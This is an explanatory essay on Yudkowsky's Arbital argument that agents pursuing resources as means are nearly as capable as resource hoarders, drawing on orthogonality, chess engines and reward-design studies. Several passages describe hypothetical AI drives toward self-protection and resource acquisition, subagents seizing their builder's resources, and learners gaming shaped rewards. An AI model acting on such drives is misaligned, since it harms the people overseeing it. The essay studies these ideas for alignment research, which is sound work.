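# Arbital's argument that instrumental goals are almost as tractable as terminal goals

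## The objection that the page answers

*Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a short page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote much of the encyclopedia Arbital, rejects the argument that an agent which wants resources such as matter and energy for their own sake will always outdo one which wants them only for some further purpose. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in order to bring about some result, and a goal is tractable if it can be achieved with a feasible amount of computation. If the argument were right, the most capable machines might all end up wanting the same thing, whatever their designers had in mind. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the parent entry on what goals an intelligent machine could have, introduces the page by noting that taking milk out of the refrigerator in order to drink it is hardly more difficult than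 taking it out because one likes taking milk out of refrigerators.

### Arbital and the page's authorship

Arbital was a website for explanations, meant as a successor to Wikipedia. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) is a history of the project by the programmer who built it. Yudkowsky brought him the idea in the summer of 2014, and they started work in January 2015. They wanted each page to explain one concept, and the software to arrange pages into a sequence suited to what the reader already knew. AI safety was the main subject, but the team reasoned that a site where one man explained AI safety would never attract a general readership, so in 2016 it turned to mathematics. Too few people were willing to write, and the first version of the project ended in 2017.

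The site stayed online, slow and half broken, until early 2025, when the staff of the forum LessWrong moved its public pages to their own wiki with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The staff's announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, puts Yudkowsky's share of the writing at about a quarter of a million words. In a comment on the announcement, one reader asked where to dispute parts of the page on instrumental goals.

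LessWrong's copy of the page is credited "Edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al." and dated 27 November 2017. This is a wiki credit, so it does not show who wrote which sentence. The date is that of the last change, so the argument may be older.

### Ends, means and paperclips

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps reach another goal. LessWrong's *Terminal vs instrumental* gives the example that people who enjoy chocolate want it terminally, whereas they want to get into a car only to drive somewhere.

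The difference shows when circumstances change. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes someone who wants chocolate, so decides to drive to the supermarket and pockets the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, the person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza. The person wanted the keys only because they believed the keys would help them get chocolate.

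The same post has a small piece of decision theory that makes the point exact. A utility function U gives each outcome O a number, and the agent's beliefs supply the probability P of each outcome given an action A. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(O | A)

Suppose your sister has pneumonia, and your utility function U assigns 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. She survives with probability 0.9 if you give her penicillin and 0.3 if you don't. These are also the expected utilities, so you give it to her. U doesn't assign a value to penicillin itself, which is valuable only because you believe it raises her chance of survival. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would lose that value, but U wouldn't change.

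Yudkowsky had already used this argument in 2007 against an earlier version of the objection, which held that an agent that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal goal of eating. He pointed out that people who believe this open car doors every day to get into their cars, without having a terminal goal of opening car doors.

The standard example in these discussions is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only terminal goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* makes the agent's utility proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Such an agent would seek enormous amounts of matter and energy, solely to turn them into paperclips. Yudkowsky contrasts it on the short page with a resource hoarder, an agent whose terminal goal is to acquire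 resources and keep them.

From outside, the two might look alike for a long while. The reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different terminal goals will seek many of the same means. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, among other things. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy.

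Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the claim in general terms: certain means raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He doubted that "drive" was the right word for this, because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but we don't usually say that people have a drive to do it.

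Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives a similar example. Everyone on a plane needed a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, and it would be a mistake to infer that they all enjoy buying tickets. In terms of the formula, convergence concerns which actions have the highest expected utility, and U need not include resources at all. Someone who raises the objection on the short page can accept all of this and grant that a paperclip maximizer would try to get resources, but still doubt that it would be very good at getting them.

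### Weak and strong orthogonality

The objection is to the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal goal (he calls these "final goals"). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the ends are reasonable. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

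Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, which holds that for any tractable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it, from a strong form. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own workings, and that pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

Some goals are hopeless for everyone. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or make the SHA-512 hash (a fixed-length string of bits that a standard formula computes from any data) of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible. An agent's failure at such goals would not be evidence against strong orthogonality, because any agent would fail at them. A goal would be evidence against strong orthogonality if people could achieve it when they had a reason to, but an agent that simply wanted it would do badly.

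Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano differed on how large an efficiency gap the thesis allows between a paperclip maximizer and other agents. In the comments under the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had understood the claim more strictly, as saying that the gap should shrink towards nothing as the agents become more sophisticated. The "almost" in the page's title fits Yudkowsky's looser standard better.

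Both forms are about which designs are possible. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. Readers still often take the thesis as a claim about likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites popular comments on a statistics site in which "orthogonal" is taken to mean "not correlated", a much stronger claim than saying that strange combinations can exist.

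### The aliens who pay for paperclips

Arbital supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens arrive on Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. Deciding how to respond would pose no special intellectual difficulty. People would have to ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and search for a policy that produces many. They would still harvest and eat food, because they could see which other activities paperclip production depends on. If the aliens instead offered a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip, the questions would be the same and no harder.

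An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same two factual questions as the people who made them for money, and on the strong form it can be at least as good at answering them. An opponent who denies this has to show that wanting paperclips for their own sake would itself make the agent worse at answering those questions. For example, the agent might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that would limit its intelligence, while a mind that made paperclips for pay would not need the blind spot. If this were true, it would refute the strong form.

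The short page has the mirror image of this case, and the two are easy to confuse.

| | The aliens' offer | The short page |
|---|---|---|
| What both agents pursue | Paperclips | Resources |
| Who wants it as a means | People, for the payment | The paperclip maximizer |
| Who wants it terminally | The paperclip maximizer | The resource hoarder |
| What Arbital claims | Wanting it terminally is no handicap | Wanting it as a means is almost no handicap |

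The alien case cannot answer the objection by itself. It is meant to show that an agent that wants something terminally does at least as well at getting it as one that wants it for a further reason. Someone who believes that hoarders gather resources better than paperclip maximizers can agree, and add that the hoarders do far better. Ruling that out requires a separate argument that pursuing resources for a further end makes an agent at most slightly worse at gathering them.

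### The objection in premises

Yudkowsky gives the objection two sentences and names nobody who holds it. The philosopher Nick Land has defended a similar view, and Christiano, in his comments on the Arbital entry, raised the possibility that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their influence have a fundamental advantage. In full, the objection runs:

1. An agent that wants resources terminally will always be much better at acquiring them than an agent that wants them only as a means.
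2. Only agents that are very good at acquiring resources turn up in the real world as competent agents.
3. Therefore every competent agent in the real world wants resources terminally.

Premise 2 is implicit in Yudkowsky's phrase "filtering on real-world competent agents". The argument also depends heavily on "always" and "much" in premise 1. If hoarders were only slightly better, or only usually better, a paperclip maximizer with a head start or more computing power could also pass the filter, and "every" would be false.

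The conclusion does not contradict weak orthogonality, since a paperclip maximizer could be a possible design even if nobody ever meets one. Premise 1 threatens strong orthogonality, because it would give the paperclip maximizer a handicap unrelated to how hard paperclips are to make.

Yudkowsky attacks premise 1. He argues that a competent planner already has to fit each step to the steps that come after it, so one more goal at the end of the chain adds little work. He does not dispute that agents who are good at getting resources do better in the real world. But if he is right about the added work, being good at getting resources is poor evidence that an agent wants them for their own sake. A little extra work could still matter where competition is fierce.

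The main Arbital entry answers a similar objection about curiosity. The objection is that a paperclip maximizer has no curiosity and only wants to look at paperclips, so it would ignore electromagnetism and fall behind more curious agents. Anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. An instrumentally efficient agent, meaning one whose choices a human could not predictably improve on, would know it too and would study electromagnetism. The short page lists this concept of efficiency among its required reading.

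The Arbital entry has much less on premise 2. A discussion of it would belong under the heading "Selection filters", but nobody wrote one. The section has only a to-do note to separate naive failures to understand instrumental convergence from "more sophisticated concerns in multipolar scenarios", meaning worlds with several powerful agents.

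## The reply, step by step

Yudkowsky's reply relies on fitting the early steps of a plan to the later ones, as people do in everyday plans. For example, someone who needs petrol to drive to the supermarket for chocolate shouldn't spend the chocolate money on petrol.

### From paperclips to a lever

The paperclip maximizer has a utility function U0, which counts paperclips. To raise U0 it works out a series of subgoals, W1, W2 and so on, each a more detailed part of the strategy than the one before. Yudkowsky describes six of them:

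| Subgoal | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| W1 | Get matter under its control |
| W2 | Explore the universe to find matter |
| W3 | Build interstellar probes |
| W10 | Gather the materials for a probe in one place |
| W20 | Lay the next 20 sets of rails for a cart that carries titanium |
| W25 | Move the left controller upward |

The agent acts in the reverse order, moving the lever first and making the paperclips last. A real plan would also branch, because some subgoals need several others and some have alternatives. Yudkowsky leaves out the branches for simplicity.

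Every subgoal in the chain is a conditional subgoal, restricted to the ways of achieving it that leave the higher goals achievable. He writes W1′ for the plain version of W1, which is to get matter under control whether or not the agent can make paperclips from it. W1′ includes outcomes such as all the iron sitting in a vault that nobody can ever open. W1 excludes them because it is the part of W1′ for which E[U0 | W1] is high, meaning that the agent expects many paperclips if W1 comes about. W2 must leave W1 and U0 achievable, W3 must also leave W2 achievable, and so on down to W25, a movement of a lever, which must leave every goal above it achievable.

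In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) found a case where a condition speeds a planner up, though one might expect all these conditions to slow it down. Reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Their test world was a grid of 72 squares, forming two rooms joined by a hallway. The program got a reward of +1 for reaching a goal in the far room and lost 1 for each step in a patch of bad ground on the way to the hallway.

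Reaching the hallway is the natural subgoal here, and the researchers gave their planner one of two ready-made routines for it. The shortest-path routine ignored the reward and went straight through the bad ground. The reward-aware routine went around it. With the reward-aware routine, the planner worked out the best route much faster than it did using single steps alone. With the shortest-path routine, it was slower than with no routine at all, perhaps because that routine was hardly ever part of a good route and the planner still had to consider it at every square. When the researchers raised the bonus for reaching the hallway from 1 to 100, even the reward-aware routine went straight through the bad ground.

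This is close to the difference between W1 and W1′, and it suggests that an agent that cares about U0 benefits from building the condition into its subgoals. But the comparison leaves out the work of finding the routines. Every planner in it also had the same final goal, so it doesn't test whether a hoarder would have an easier time.

### Laying rails without thinking about paperclips

Yudkowsky grants that an efficient planner doesn't think about the future of the universe each time it moves a lever. An agent that did would never get anything done. When the planner lays rails for a titanium cart, it can rely on the fact that good rails are much the same whatever the titanium is for. It can therefore work out where the rails go while barely considering the probe and without considering the paperclips at all.

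This works only while the planner considers ordinary options. One way to get rails laid is to build another superintelligence whose only goal is to lay train tracks. It would lay a great many, and then use up the matter that the agent would have made into paperclips. A planner that searches widely enough to find this option has to check its distant consequences. Yudkowsky expects the large majority of choices to need no such check.

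An agent that wants to hoard the galaxy's matter needs the same check in the same place as one that wants to make paperclips from it. A superintelligence that covers the galaxy in railway track is equally bad for both.

### What the hoarder saves

The hoarder's utility function, U1, is to acquire and hoard resources. The hoarder's chain is a little shorter because it has no use for paperclips, but it still needs probes, titanium and rails, and these can interfere with each other. A probe that burns the fuel the mines depend on is bad for either agent. Yudkowsky points out that an agent that couldn't keep its steps from interfering with each other couldn't win a game of Go, or even walk across a room without tangling its limbs. Most of the thinking goes into how to build a probe or a factory at all, and the hoarder also has to prevent these conflicts and check the result against U1. It therefore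 gains little from not having to check against U0.

Some invented numbers make the claim easier to see. Suppose the paperclip maximizer spends 1,000 units of computation on a plan:

| Work | Units |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 960 |
| Conflicts between steps | 30 |
| Checking against the final goal | 10 |

An agent that dropped the last line entirely would save 10 units, or 1%. The hoarder can't, because it has a final goal too. If checking against U1 takes 4 units, the hoarder saves 6, or 0.6%.

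The result depends on the 10, and Yudkowsky has no measurement to replace it. He says only that most of the work "does not seem like" it should go into the final check. This is easy to believe for paperclips, where the final goal matters at a few large decisions and hardly anywhere else. Someone who thought the final goal affected a third of all the steps would write 300 in the last line, and the hoarder's advantage could then be large.

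The saving also depends on how the final check grows. If the engineering became a hundred times harder and the check still took 10 units, the saving would shrink to about 0.01%. Christiano took strong orthogonality to imply that the gap shrinks in this way. If the check grew in proportion to the engineering, the gap would stay at 1% however sophisticated the agents became.

### Thinking less well and owning less

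The claim so far is about how much computation thinking takes. A paperclip maximizer could think exactly as well as a hoarder and still end up with far fewer resources, simply because its goal is different.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both agents are equally good at planning and mining, and that each comes across ten asteroids of 100 tonnes. The hoarder takes all ten. The paperclip maximizer leaves two alone because they contain nothing it could turn into paperclips, machinery or fuel. It then makes paperclips out of 600 of its 800 tonnes.

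| | Hoarder | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes within reach | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tonnes taken | 1,000 | 800 |
| Tonnes made into paperclips | 0 | 600 |
| Tonnes still free for use | 1,000 | 200 |

The hoarder has five times as much free matter, but none of the difference comes from better thinking. The paperclip maximizer also knew how to collect the last two asteroids, and it would have done so as efficiently as the hoarder if somebody had offered it paperclips for them.

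The objection's first premise, that agents which want resources for their own sake are much better at acquiring them, conflates holding more resources with being better at working out how to get them. Hoarders often do hold more in the end, and Yudkowsky doesn't need to deny that. His argument directly answers the claim that they are better at working out how to get resources. The gap in holdings also opens late. Before it makes any paperclips, the paperclip maximizer has 800 tonnes to the hoarder's 1,000, and it might put off making them for a very long time if the matter were more useful as mines and probes.

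### The queen and the centre

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. A chess program could be built from parts that compete to choose each move, with one part always favouring protection of the queen and another always favouring control of the centre. He says this has never been the most efficient way to play. The best programs look for the move that gives the highest chance of winning, given the moves they are likely to make afterwards, and they give up the queen if that wins the game.

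The obvious difficulty is that no program can play every line out to the end before it moves. It needs a cheap way to tell what a queen is worth to its chances, and a value function provides one. This is a function that gives each position a score equal to the expected final result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used one in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. For a position s and a final result z,

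v(s) ≈ E[z | s], where z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², which moves its predictions towards the game's result. A queen's worth in a given position, which nobody specifies, is the difference between v with the queen on the board and v without it. Calculating this takes two runs of the network and no search.

A piece's value varies a great deal with the position. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) define this value as the change in a chess engine's evaluation when the piece is removed, and they trained a network to predict it. For a black bishop on the same square in two games, the network predicted about 4.5 pawns where White's pawns blocked the bishop's diagonal, and 9.5 where the bishop had a leading part in an attack. A simpler network, given only the type of piece and its square, predicted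 about 5.4 for both bishops. A rule to protect bishops regardless of the position would, like the simpler network, fail to account for this difference.

A means to a goal can also lose all its value. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes a version of chess in which players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero used the new rule in about half of 10,000 games, mostly to get rid of a pawn. Around 1% of these captures were of its own queen, and most of those were unnecessary moves in positions it was already winning. Its training gave it no reason to win quickly, so once the win was safe, the queen had no further value. A component that always protected the queen would have prevented these captures.

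### How engines price a piece now

Stockfish, the open-source engine that usually wins the computer championships, fits Yudkowsky's description better now than it did when he wrote. In 2016, as Silver and colleagues describe, it scored a position by adding up features that its developers had chosen and weighted, such as material, mobility and king safety. This design was somewhere between his two pictures. The queen had a value of its own, whether or not it would help win the game at hand. But the engine had no competing parts, because every feature went into a single score, and a deep search made up for much of the score's error.

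In 2020 the developers added a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained it on the evaluations that searches had given to millions of positions, so it could quickly estimate what a search would have found. With version 15.1, Stockfish stopped tying its score to the value of a pawn. A score of +1 now means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. Version 16.1 removed the handcrafted scoring completely.

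The Stockfish team trained the network for version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Leela's developers fit their network's value output to the results of games, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). So how much Stockfish will give up for a queen now depends indirectly, through Leela, on game results.

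A program with a good value function can even play well without looking beyond its next move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) had a Leela network evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result. It solved 97.2% of 10,000 chess puzzles and had the highest rating of the searchless programs they compared. *Beyond Search-Imitation* rates such programs at up to human master level, and avoids the word "grandmaster" because ratings depend so much on the opponents.

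The search happens earlier instead, during training. Monroe and colleagues note that generating the training games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations for every position. The strongest engines also still search while they play, but selectively. At a search depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per turn on average, which its developers say is why it overlooks some short checkmates.

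Yudkowsky allows that some consequences may be too subtle for the available computing power, but he denies that the difference between W1 and W1′ is one of them. Any human reader can see that matter which can't become paperclips is useless to a paperclip maximizer, so seeing it takes no more computing power than a human brain has, which is trivial for a superintelligence.

Chess supports one part of his argument well. A program can value a means by how much it helps achieve the end, with little computation when choosing a move, and the best programs do this. But all of these programs are built to win, so none of them shows how well a program would keep its queen if that were its terminal goal. One could build such a program by setting the training target z to +1 whenever its queen survives the game and leaving the rest of AlphaZero's training unchanged. Each run of the network would take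 the same amount of computation as before. The new target might still be easier to learn than winning, but the chess results can't show how much easier.

### Five percent, and who would build a hoarder

Making paperclips is a simple goal, but a more complicated goal might require checks almost everywhere. Yudkowsky's example is "fun-theoretic eudaimonia", his term for a future full of lives worth living. An agent with this goal might have to constantly check that none of its computations are conscious beings. He supposes for the sake of argument that such checks increase the amount of computation needed by 5%.

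He answers that a competent agent can just accept the 5% overhead. The overhead doesn't make the agent impossible or stupid, although a rival without it might have an edge.

He then considers what such an agent would do when it builds subagents to work on parts of its plan. It could build ones that use 5% more computation and stay coordinated on the real goal, or ones that use less but hoard resources and never give them back. Building hoarders saves resources only in the very short term, because the agent loses whatever they gather and they may also try to take the rest of its resources. He concludes that no agent that chooses its actions to maximize U0 will build a subagent that generally maximizes U1.

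The word "generally" allows for a machine that collects titanium within fixed limits, much as the rail-layer lays rails. The conclusion also assumes that the builder can foresee what its subagents will do and can give them any goal. A builder with less foresight might sometimes do better with a subagent that pursues the means as an end in itself.

### A friendlier reading of the same feature

Yudkowsky uses the conditions built into instrumental goals to argue that a paperclip maximizer would be about as capable as a hoarder. In January 2025 the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell suggested that the same conditions could make an AI safer.

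They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. But fetching cocoa powder is an instrumental goal, and if the oven melted during the trip to the shop, the cake couldn't be baked. There are more such constraints in a restaurant where several chefs work for its long-term success. No chef knows what tomorrow's customers will order, so each avoids using up ingredients that the others might need. A chef who has used some of the eggs puts the rest back where the others will look for them. Plates, counter space and money are useful for nearly every dish, so a chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant leaves them free for colleagues, while one who cared only about the cake might grab as much of them as possible.

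Wentworth and Lorell think this looks a lot like corrigibility, the property of an AI that doesn't resist correction and stays open about what it is doing. They suggest building a mind that has only instrumental goals and no terminal goal. It would try not to interfere with the means that almost everyone needs, so it would mostly stay out of the way of other people's plans, whatever those plans were for.

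The chefs are considerate because they all want the restaurant to do well. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such a chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. The paperclip maximizer is in the same position, since the condition on W1 protects the later steps towards paperclips but does nothing for people who need the iron for something else. Wentworth and Lorell try to avoid this problem by extending the chefs' consideration to the whole world and removing the shared goal. But the chefs also relied on that goal to decide who should have the last clean plate. If two strangers need the same iron for different ends, a mind that cares only about keeping iron available has no obvious way to choose between them.

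## Whether limited agents do better by wanting the means itself

Yudkowsky's reply covers agents that can see how their means serve their ends at least as well as a human could. A much less capable agent might not realise that paperclips require iron, and it would then make more paperclips if it wanted iron for its own sake.

### Hunger and descendants

People are one example. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but people eat because they are hungry, and hardly anyone calculates how a meal will affect how many descendants they have. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked in *Information, evolution and utility* why people want anything besides descendants.

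In their model a person makes one choice, such as whether to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. It has probability p if the person eats and q if not. The person estimates both from noisy signals, and has to use the same rule for every kind of signal. Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of eating, and δ the person's estimate of it. Success is worth 1 to the person, and the act of eating is worth y. The person eats whenever

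y + δ > 0

and the value of y that gives the best chance of success satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The person should be undecided exactly when a perfect reasoner with the same signals would be. If the person reads the signals correctly, wanting only descendants (y = 0) works best. If the person misreads them in the close cases, it generally helps to like or dislike eating for its own sake.

In one example, the person knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the person's signal about it is pure noise. The best y is 1/3, which raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. Someone who knew q would reach about 55.6%.

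How strong a want should be therefore depends on the error it corrects, and even a very useful act may not need to be wanted for itself. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex, and know that courtship leads to it, need no separate taste for courtship. They also explain that selection supplied wants instead of knowledge because a mutation can easily make people like carrots a little more, while a brain born knowing what vitamin A does would take vastly more trial and error to produce.

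### Choosing a reward for a weak learner

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in learning programs. The reward in reinforcement learning usually expresses the designer's goal directly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. In their framework a fitness function F scores the agent's whole lifetime by the designer's goal, while the agent learns from a reward function r, which may be different. The optimal reward is

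r* = the r in R that maximizes E[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions the designer can choose from, and h is the history of one agent's life in an environment drawn at random from a given range. A different kind of learner may have a different r*. As long as R includes the designer's own goal, r* can't do worse than that goal, and it may do better.

They tested this in a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between lifetimes. An agent's fitness rose by one for each step it wasn't hungry, and eating relieved hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

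Many of these reward functions gave higher fitness than the best one based on hunger alone. The best subtracted 0.05 for each step the agent spent hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for each step it spent hungry and not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 was in effect a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the hunger-only ones had such a penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents drank plenty and ate too little.

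The hunger reward could in principle have taught the agents to drink, because their learning method estimates how much future reward each action leads to. But this learning takes time. In another experiment, the agents lived for 20,000 steps, and food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half. The best reward function encouraged hungry agents to open boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues attribute the advantage to the agents' short lives. With enough time in an unchanging world and a suitable learning method, rewarding only eating would have led to the best behaviour.

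### Short plans and poor memories

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the agent's limits directly. Their agent was a simulated bird that looked for worms in three short dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. They set the bird to plan between 0 and 9 steps ahead, and it never needed more than 8 steps to reach and eat a worm. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mix of two rewards, one for eating and one for novelty, meaning actions the bird had not recently taken in the same situation.

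At planning depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever its rewards were. At depth 8 or more, no reward did better than one for worms alone. At the depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never gain from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. This agrees with Yudkowsky's view of very capable agents.

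In three other versions the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but had a different weakness. The table gives the worms eaten per 10,000 steps.

| The bird's weakness | Reward for worms only | Best mix of rewards | Roughly the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couldn't see distant worms or remember which corridors were empty | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Couldn't tell its two positions in a dark room apart | 138 | 895 | 903 |
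| Didn't understand that the wind depended on where the worm was | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The forgetful bird that wanted only worms did far worse than a bird moving at random, which ate about 60 worms. The forgetful bird got stuck because it expected worms where it had found them before. The best mix of rewards gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating. In the dark room and the wind, the most useful extra reward was a negative one that kept the bird away from places where its predictions had often been wrong.

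### Wants that evolve

In these experiments the researchers picked the rewards by searching for the highest score. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let rewards evolve without anyone scoring them. Their simulated animals inherited rewards for food and movement, with random changes, and learned from them during their lives. Animals with more energy lived longer and had more offspring. A liking for food evolved from random starting values. Movement uses energy, so a mild dislike of it would be expected, and this evolved in some cases. In others the animals evolved a strong liking for movement, which can make them too active and inefficient at finding food.

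An agent can also keep wanting something after it stops being useful. Someone who liked penicillin for its own sake might go on taking it after learning that it did harm. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population in which parents adjusted their rewards from experience before passing them on. The population gave up a behaviour that its original rewards had encouraged but that turned out to be harmful. Bailey considered rewarding animals only for surviving offspring, but an animal would then have to do many unrewarded things before it received any reward, so learning would be slow.

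### The noisy television

A reward for a means can also trap an agent. Researchers often reward agents for seeing things they failed to predict, to make them explore. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) discusses a known failure of this method, in which the agent finds a television that flips channels at random and never leaves, because it can't predict the next picture. The opposite reward, for correct predictions, can leave an agent sitting in front of a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

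Lidayan and colleagues produced a trap of their own in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley must back up one slope to gain enough momentum to reach a flag on the opposite hill. The car loses a point at every step until it reaches the flag or runs out of time. The researchers added a reward for being far from the bottom of the valley. This helped the car climb higher early in training, but it later learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the run and the extra reward.

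One way to keep such a reward harmless is to pay the agent for progress instead of for being in a good place. Ng and colleagues worked out the condition in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each move from s to s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of T moves, the terms in the middle cancel, and the discounted total of the extra rewards is

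γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)

The route between the first state and the last doesn't affect the total extra reward. Over a long run, the first term shrinks towards zero, provided φ is bounded, and the agent can't change the second. The behaviour that earned the most without the extra reward therefore still earns the most with it. If a television had a high potential, the agent would get extra reward for reaching it but none for staying there.

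When Lidayan and colleagues used the car's distance from the bottom as the potential, the car no longer learned to avoid the flag, but it didn't learn any faster, possibly because it lost reward whenever it rolled back to gain momentum. They then based the potential on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training. That distance never falls, and the width of the valley limits it, so the extra reward eventually runs out. With this potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner and didn't go on to avoid it.

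Harmless rewards of Ng's kind would not have helped the forgetful bird. As Singh and colleagues point out, they leave the agent's best policy unchanged, and the best policy the bird could work out from its faulty model was to stay stuck. It needed a reason to keep exploring all its life. The novelty reward gave it one by permanently changing its goal, but the distance reward also permanently changed the car's goal, so a designer has to test whether a particular want makes up for a particular weakness.

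### What a weak subagent should want

These results count against Yudkowsky's claim that an agent maximizing U0 would never build a subagent that generally maximizes U1. The designers of the forgetful bird wanted worms, and got far more by building a bird that mostly wanted novelty. A paperclip maximizer that could spare only a little computing power for each mining robot might likewise do well to build robots that like titanium.

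But this gives little support to the idea that competent agents must want resources for their own sake. The researchers judged every reward by how well it served their own goal, and they could have run the same search for any other goal, such as having the bird collect paperclips instead of worms. The best rewards also still rewarded the agent for eating, and wanting water too strongly made it eat less, so none of these agents resembles one that only hoards resources.

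Building such subagents has drawbacks. The designer has to search for the right reward, which in the food-and-water experiment meant testing thousands of candidates. The subagent may also keep wanting something after that want stops being useful. Many people struggle not to overeat because their appetites evolved when food was less plentiful. Similarly, a robot that likes titanium could become a problem once the paperclip maximizer has enough of it.

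### Goals that have to reach the details

An agent that understands how each step leads to a distant goal might still be at some disadvantage for having that goal. In his comments under Arbital's entry on orthogonality, Christiano suggested two ways this could happen.

Christiano thought that a system's medium-level behaviour might have to reflect its goal, because nothing could steer "generic" behaviour towards a goal that wasn't already built into that behaviour. If only a billionth of the system's storage and internal communication carries information about its goal, the goal can guide behaviour only on a large scale. A more complicated goal would then take at least slightly more work to pursue.

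The best reply is that a system can point to its goal without copying it everywhere. Christiano's example is an agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. He answered that even the pointer might take up more space than the simplest goals. But an agent can do most of the work on rails and probes without looking up its goal, and "make paperclips" isn't much longer than "hoard resources". The disadvantage would mainly affect agents with complicated goals, and Christiano thought orthogonality was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

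His other suggestion concerns sense data, the information that reaches an agent through its sensors. Some useful algorithms might work by optimizing sense data, such as a reward signal. Making them pursue things in the outside world instead might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources, in which case the efficiency gap would never close. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its sense data. It would be hard to alter AIXI-tl to care about making diamonds.

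This would be a real disadvantage, but the hoarder would share it, because a hoarder wants a vault full of matter and not just a camera that shows a full vault. An agent would avoid the disadvantage only if it wanted only a high reading on its own sensor. If such an agent gathered resources, it would do so to protect or raise the reading, so it too would want them only as a means.

### When the concepts change

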